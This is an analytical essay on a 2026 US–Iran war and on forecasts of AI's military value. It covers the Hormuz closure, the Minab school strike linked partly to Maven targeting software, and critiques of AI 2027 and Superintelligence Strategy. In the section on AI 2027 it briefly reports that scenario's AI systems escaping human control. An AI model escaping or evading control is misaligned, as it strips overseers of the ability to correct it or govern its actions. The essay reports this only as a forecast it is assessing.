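The greater loss came from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The closure left about 150 freight ships stuck within days and caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. After the 2019 attack on Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia regained its old output within weeks because its tankers could still sail. In 2026, Gulf producers could repair a plant and still have no way to ship what it made until the strait reopened.

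A few mines and drones can keep a shipping lane nearly empty because shipowners will not risk their vessels, so Iran did not need anything like 13,000 strikes. But Iran's strategic attacks have not won the war either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drone Disruption* (2026) describes them as an attempt to split the Gulf states from the United States, yet Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates responded by attacking Iran.

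### Where the war stands

A ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks failed a few days later, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two countries signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades. In *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, Turse (2026) called it a return to the status quo, with the strait open and no nuclear deal. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships.

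By 30 November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in March, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The American blockade was back in force, and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships in the strait. Iran's Houthi allies were repeatedly attacking Saudi oil infrastructure.

On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. The same day, Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade and that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would. Two days later Iran claimed that another tanker had hit a mine, Ya Libnan reported.

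| Aim | Position in early December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the government | Khamenei is dead, but his son rules and the Revolutionary Guard is intact enough to fight | No |
| Remove the missile threat | Iran has suffered heavy losses but still launches missiles and drones | Partly |
| End enrichment | Most known plants are wrecked; one plant and the uranium stockpile are unverified | Unknown |
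| Reopen the strait | Tankers passed freely before the war and now risk attack | No |

The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to the Republicans' defeat in that month's elections.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children, and other counts range from 150 to 175. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. As with the Baghdad bunker in 1991, the weapons seem to have hit their intended target, but the information about it was wrong.

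The Iranian primary school that was attacked occupied a building that had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A wall separating the building from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American press reports, states that satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch by 2018. It adds that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. One source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the target list identified the building as a factory.

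In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a likelier cause of the strike on an Iranian school than new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view, adding that reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photographs had little reason to doubt the target. By September, the reported findings had changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The headline overstates the software's role, since it was only one of several causes.

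Some officers had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.

These accounts fit together fairly well. Analysts had left a wrong entry in a database, and officers may have trusted the software to catch it when nobody had set it up to do so. But the evidence comes mostly from anonymous officials, who may prefer to blame a program or another agency. According to ProPublica, Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had hit the school. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

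Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the speed of the campaign. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each one received just under three minutes of thought. That would be true only if a single team had handled every target in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly an hour for each, and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war.

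Speed still matters because attackers who strike faster act more often on errors already in their data. If one entry in every 1,000 is badly out of date, attackers making 100 strikes a day would hit a wrong building about every ten days. At 1,000 strikes a day, they would hit one about every day and have less time to learn from the first mistake. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

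### Success, or an old mistake?

The case that the campaign succeeded depends on judging it by limited aims. The attackers gained control of the air, killed much of Iran's leadership, and intercepted most of the missiles and drones fired at them. Smith thought air power might well be enough to set back Iran's nuclear and missile forces for some years, if the attackers accepted that they might have to strike again. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that Iran's drone attacks make control of the air more important. This defence of air power is reasonable, but it gives up the promise of regime change, and nobody outside Iran can verify the nuclear setback.

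Arquilla sees another failure of the belief, going back to Mitchell, that bombing an enemy's homeland can win a war. He thinks AI is much more useful for helping troops in battle. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated aims. That slightly understates the damage to Iran's forces, but it describes the political result well. The critics have a stronger case about this war than about any earlier one. Arquilla fairly says that bombing Iraqi cities and infrastructure did little for the ground forces in 1991, but direct attacks on Iraqi troops helped those forces a great deal.

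The best evidence against the prediction is that 38 days of bombing at unprecedented speed ended in a ceasefire without Iran's surrender. The United States has since relied heavily on a naval blockade, which works slowly. If Iran eventually makes concessions because it cannot export oil, the air campaign will at most have been decisive in combination with the blockade.

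## What the record implies for forecasts of AI's military value

In the war with Iran, AI mainly helped officers find and approve targets faster. Many forecasters expect far more of it. In 2017 Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in Michael Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, 2018). The more detailed forecasts usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people, or superintelligence, which would far outdo them.

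### What the forecasts claim

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without neutralising their nuclear weapons, and might gain that position through a new generation of drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. That would take something like sensors that reveal every submarine, or a missile defence that lets almost nothing through.

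"Superintelligence Strategy" compares a country that alone had superintelligence with the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison only partly supports the paper's argument, because Cortés took the Aztec capital with thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. Spanish weapons were decisive at most in combination with those advantages. The paper also gives no dates for its superweapons and describes what AI "could" or "might" do, so this part of the forecast is hard to refute.

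*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rival states will meet any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and argues that the relative ease of such sabotage already deters the great powers. This relies on the Air Corps Tactical School's idea that a few sites are vital. Data centres may fit the idea better than ball-bearing plants did, since advanced chips are expensive and few factories make them. But owners can also spread computing over many sites and keep copies of a model elsewhere.

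*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, has much more precise dates. In it, AI outperforms the best programmers in March 2027 and the best people at every intellectual task that December. The leading country gains "a decisive technological and military advantage" by default, and the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender. In 2028, AI systems design new weapons and direct the building of factories that are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. None of these dates had arrived by December 2026.

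The timetable in *AI 2027* fits poorly with the idea that a short lead decides everything. China is two or three months behind in late 2027, but robot production doesn't reach a million a month until the end of 2028. In the ending where the race continues, both countries are "bristling with new weapons" by 2029, when they make a deal. By then the AI systems have escaped human control. A defender of the forecast could reply that the AI systems get through a century of thinking in six months, so a three-month lead might be worth decades of research. That reply works best for cyberattacks, which need no factories. In August 2027 of the scenario, American officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare.

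Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and that the resulting military advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for a country to impose its will and stay ahead indefinitely.

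Defence companies and officials tend to make claims about nearer-term systems. Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, predicts in *Agentic Warfare* that the first nation to make full use of AI agents in military decisions "will shape the course of the 21st century". The Washington Times (2026) quotes the company as saying that the advantage will come from faster decisions, not from better jets, missiles or drone swarms alone. According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, AI already cuts the time for some decisions from days to minutes. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to "prove to be decisive".

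The CSIS claim about speed is testable, and Maven's record broadly supports it. But the claims about what speed will achieve include no explanation of how an enemy would lose. A former CIA director predicted that autonomous systems will start to direct other autonomous systems by 2030, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). That forecast covers which weapons will exist, but not who will win with them.

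Others expect AI to weaken the strongest powers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and guided weapons. He points out that Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days while American aircraft dominated its skies. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) goes further and describes the American military as increasingly crippled by obsolescence, much like Russia's. Scharre's version fits the evidence better, because Iran held out and did a lot of damage but has not won.

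### Doubts about turning software into power

Most critics accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that a country can quickly turn that into military power. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and that robotics and manufacturing progress more slowly than software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the case again, noting that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

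Some optimists about AI leave room for this objection. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. But he takes no position on robotics, so even if he is right, a government could not work out from his forecast how many drones it could build in 2028. He expects competition to push armed forces past their caution, though that may take a while. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

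Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance through AI. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. According to a LawAI commentary, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. This is a good argument about a war between the United States and China, but it gives no reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons, which have been the targets of most bombing campaigns since 1945.

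A mistaken forecast could also start a war. AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so Rendall and colleagues worry that two countries might go to war, each believing it would probably win. RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think that believing in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous. They recommend that countries make their AI industries more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI weapons.

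### Seven things to forecast separately

"Military value" covers too much for one forecast. For strategic attack it helps to ask about seven quantities one at a time.

| Quantity | How AI could change it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hit | Homing by machine vision wastes fewer weapons | Cheap drones have cut it sharply, though AI's share is unclear |
| Number of strikes | Fewer people can plan more strikes | Clear increase |
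| Interception | Drones resist jamming; defenders aim better | No public figures isolate the effect of AI |
| Choice of target | Analysts find the plants on which others depend | Faster selection, but little sign of better selection |
| Damage assessment | Software compares images before and after a strike | Little public evidence |
| Repair time | Attackers pick parts that are hard to replace; defenders plan repairs better | Some refinery repairs have become longer, but people chose the targets |
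| Political outcome | Only through the other six | No visible change |

In war, AI has measurably changed only the number of strikes. Maven let the Americans strike about ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as they could have before, though the pace of strikes soon slowed.

Cost per hit has probably changed more, but mostly for other reasons. It works out as

cost per hit = price of one weapon ÷ share of weapons that hit.

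Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, quotes the retired general Mark Milley and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, as saying that a team of ten $500 drones can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. If machine vision doubled the share of drones that hit, the cost would fall from $5,000 to $2,500, which would hardly matter against a $10 million target. Commercial parts had already made the drones cheap. Better homing is worth more when weapons are expensive or scarce, as long-range ones tend to be.

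Choosing targets requires both finding them and judging what destroying them will achieve. Software can now find a vehicle in a satellite image quickly, but deciding whether destroying refineries will make a government stop fighting is a different problem, which Warden failed to solve in 1991. Similarly, Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue that armed forces are wrong to race to deploy AI and should try to become better at analysis.

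### A worked example

The simple model of repairs is useful for combining several of these quantities. In it, users need 80 of 100 identical units. If one unit is lost each day and repairs take 20 days, 20 units end up offline and the remaining 80 meet users' needs.

Suppose AI lets the attacker strike five times as often. If the defender did nothing, all 100 units would be offline within 20 days. Instead, the defender learns to intercept 60 percent of the attacks and halves the repair time to ten days. Then

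offline capacity = 5 attacks a day × 0.4 that get through × 10 days = 20 units.

The attacker is putting in five times as much effort, but output has not changed. If repair time had stayed at 20 days, 40 units would be offline and output would fall by a quarter, from 80 to 60.

| Attacks per day | Intercepted | Repair time (days) | Units offline | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20 | 20 | none |
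| 5 | none | 20 | 100 | total |
| 5 | none | 10 | 50 | three-eighths |
| 5 | 60% | 20 | 40 | one-quarter |
| 5 | 60% | 10 | 20 | none |

The numbers in this example are invented. A defender who could neither stop attacks nor repair the damage would lose. The share of attacks it must stop depends heavily on repair time. To avoid any shortage at five attacks a day, it has to stop 60 percent if repairs take ten days, 80 percent if they take 20, and about 87 percent if they take 30. An attacker who finds the parts that are slowest to replace can therefore gain as much as one who builds many more drones.

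The same drop in a defender's interception rate has a larger proportional effect when the rate is high. A fall from 90 to 80 percent doubles the number of weapons that get through, while a fall from 60 to 50 percent increases it by only a quarter. AI that helps a few more drones get past a strong defence could therefore increase damage by a larger proportion than the same improvement against a weak one.

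The example also shows how much damage assessment matters. The row showing a total loss assumes that the attacker always knows which units still work. If it chose targets at random from all 100, many strikes would hit wreckage, and about 50 units would be offline instead of 100. Output would fall by three-eighths instead of stopping.

The defender has to pay for interceptors and repair crews, so a campaign that cuts no output can still be worthwhile if it costs the defender more than the attacker.

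### Why AI might break the pattern

One reason to expect AI to break with the past record is that it could be used in large numbers of cheap weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) examines how AI might change the balance between quantity and quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates the result with 300 excellent robotic fighters against 950 simpler ones, where the better aircraft destroy nine enemies for each one they lose.

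The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a formula from the time of the First World War. A larger force has more aircraft shooting and also gives each of its own aircraft a smaller share of the enemy's fire, so numbers count twice:

fighting strength = quality × number².

The better force has 300 aircraft and a score of 9 × 300² = 810,000. The larger one has 950 aircraft and a score of 950² = 902,500, so it wins with about 300 aircraft left. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 could cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. If the same ratio held here, the winning force would be about a third cheaper than the losing one. AI matters because aircraft without pilots need no cockpits or flying hours and can be stored for years like missiles.

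The law describes forces that can all shoot at one another, so it doesn't apply to drones attacking a refinery. But an air force that wins a battle between such forces can then bomb what it likes.

Cheap weapons also allow constant re-attack. Leuna recovered whenever the bombers were busy elsewhere, while Ukrainian drones cut Russian refining almost in half in November 2026 by returning nearly every day. The worked example understates this effect because it keeps repair time fixed however many units break, when in reality crews and spare parts run out. If crews can repair two units a day and the attacker knocks out two and a half, a system with 20 units offline has 40 offline after 40 days, and it keeps losing capacity until the attacks ease. A moderate increase in strikes could then cause a collapse with no warning signs in the earlier months.

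An attacker could also go after the repairs, by hitting stores of spare transformers and factories that make parts, or by timing each strike for when a plant is about to restart. The Allies did the last of these in 1944 with reconnaissance aircraft, and constant drone surveillance would make it much easier. (The laws of war generally protect repair crews, who are mostly civilians.)

AI might also improve the choice of targets. In 1942 the Economic Objectives Unit toured British factories to learn which buildings mattered in German ones. An AI system could combine engineering documents, trade records and satellite images to look for the component that everything else needs, for every plant in a country. This is sensible to try, but there is little public sign that anyone has found a target like Schkopau or Leuna this way.

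Hendrycks and colleagues think this understates AI's potential military value. They argue that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military innovation at once. An attacker might then avoid the contest between strikes and repairs, for example by disabling a country's defences with a cyberattack before a war had properly begun.

### Why it might not

Defenders use AI too. At a live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025, pictured in the paper by Steckler, NATO tested Merops, an AI-powered system that launches interceptors at drones. The RAND team also expects AI to help forces hide, since software could direct swarms of decoys, invent radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. According to ScienceBlog, the team thinks the fog of war may get thicker, because even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have. The team is mildly hopeful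 about cyber defence, because AI could remove many flaws from software before anyone installs it.

Drones and the defenses against them have changed quickly in Ukraine. When jamming cut the link between pilots and drones, Ukrainian units bought small computer-vision models that let a drone lock on to its target from beyond the jammers' reach. Russia extended the range of its jammers and hid targets behind smoke. Some improvements now last about three weeks. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, draws on the Red Queen effect, in which competitors have to keep improving just to hold their positions, and Jevons's paradox, in which people use more of something in total as it becomes cheaper to use. Cheaper strikes may well lead both sides to strike more and save nothing.

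Rivals also copy successful methods. Wirtz revisits the warnings that the strategist Colin Gray gave in 1996, when enthusiasts were proclaiming a revolution in military affairs. Gray thought that a method's success invites countermeasures and that commercial technology would spread especially fast. He also warned that new capabilities bring new vulnerabilities, which applies to any force that depends on one software platform. Guided weapons did spread, though the United States kept a large lead for about two decades. AI could spread faster, because a thief can copy a model, whereas rivals have to build a stealth bomber. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model early in 2027.

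Finally, AI does not determine when a government gives up. Scharre, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, thinks that even in wars between robots "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". That may be too strong, since Serbia gave up Kosovo after fairly light losses. But North Vietnam, Ukraine and Iran all kept fighting after losing things that planners had considered vital. Making it cheaper to destroy a power station does not reduce what the other side stands to lose by surrendering.

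The case against the claims about strikes looks stronger so far. Defenders have adapted in almost every campaign, and AI gives them new ways to do so. The claims about superintelligence are much harder to judge from this history, because nothing in it resembles a system that invents new kinds of weapon every month.

### How far the comparison goes

A few wars can support only loose conclusions. Suppose a dozen campaigns since 1943 are counted and none is judged decisive alone. A method with a 22 percent chance of success in each campaign would still fail in all twelve about 5 percent of the time, so the true chance could be that high. If Kosovo counts as a success, the same reasoning allows a chance of about 34 percent. Both figures are too precise, because the campaigns were not independent. The American air force flew many of them and carried its doctrine from one to the next.

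The campaigns are also a skewed sample. A government that gives in to a threat never gets bombed, so the easiest successes leave no campaign to study, and air power looks less effective than it is. But attackers usually pick weaker opponents, which makes air power look more effective. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The Iran war cannot be compared with the same war fought without Maven, and the estimate that faster targeting saved about three months of bombing is mostly arithmetic. The British team that compared bombed and unbombed railway districts in 1944 came as close to a fair test as anyone has. Armed forces could run a similar test today by introducing AI tools to some units before others and publishing the results, but they have little reason to publish.

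Forecasts based on present wars may also be wrong. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist writing in Foreign Affairs, says small drones have done so well in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air and the front has barely moved since 2023. An army that could manoeuvre might suffer much less from them. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) lists deep uncertainty about AI's effects among its most important findings.

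Technology does sometimes break with the past. A forecaster who had studied every raid of the war up to the summer of 1944 could not have foreseen from them that one bomb would destroy a city a year later. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence could produce a comparable "wonder weapon". But historians still argue about how much the atomic bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, so even that example only partly supports the expectation that one weapon will settle a war.

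### Questions to put to a forecast

1. What would show that the forecast was wrong, and by what date? "Will shape the century" has no answer.
2. Does "decisive" mean alone? If not, what else has to happen, and who is going to do it?
3. Which of the seven quantities is supposed to change, and by how much compared with the same force without AI? Comparing a modern force with the bombers of 1943 credits AI with eighty years of other improvements.
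4. How much can the target system lose before anyone important goes short? For Russian refining the answer was about a sixth of capacity, and for most of two years that was enough.
5. What interception rate and repair time does the forecaster assume after a month, and after a year? A forecast that uses the first week's figures throughout assumes that the defender will not adapt.
6. Can the attacker keep up the pace? The first night's total matters less than the number of weapons that factories can deliver each month.
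7. How soon will the enemy have the same tools, and is that sooner than the advantage can be used?
8. Who in the enemy government would decide to stop, and what would happen to them if they did?
9. Who gains if people believe the forecast? Companies selling AI and air forces seeking budgets have obvious interests, which is a reason to check their numbers and not a reason to reject them.
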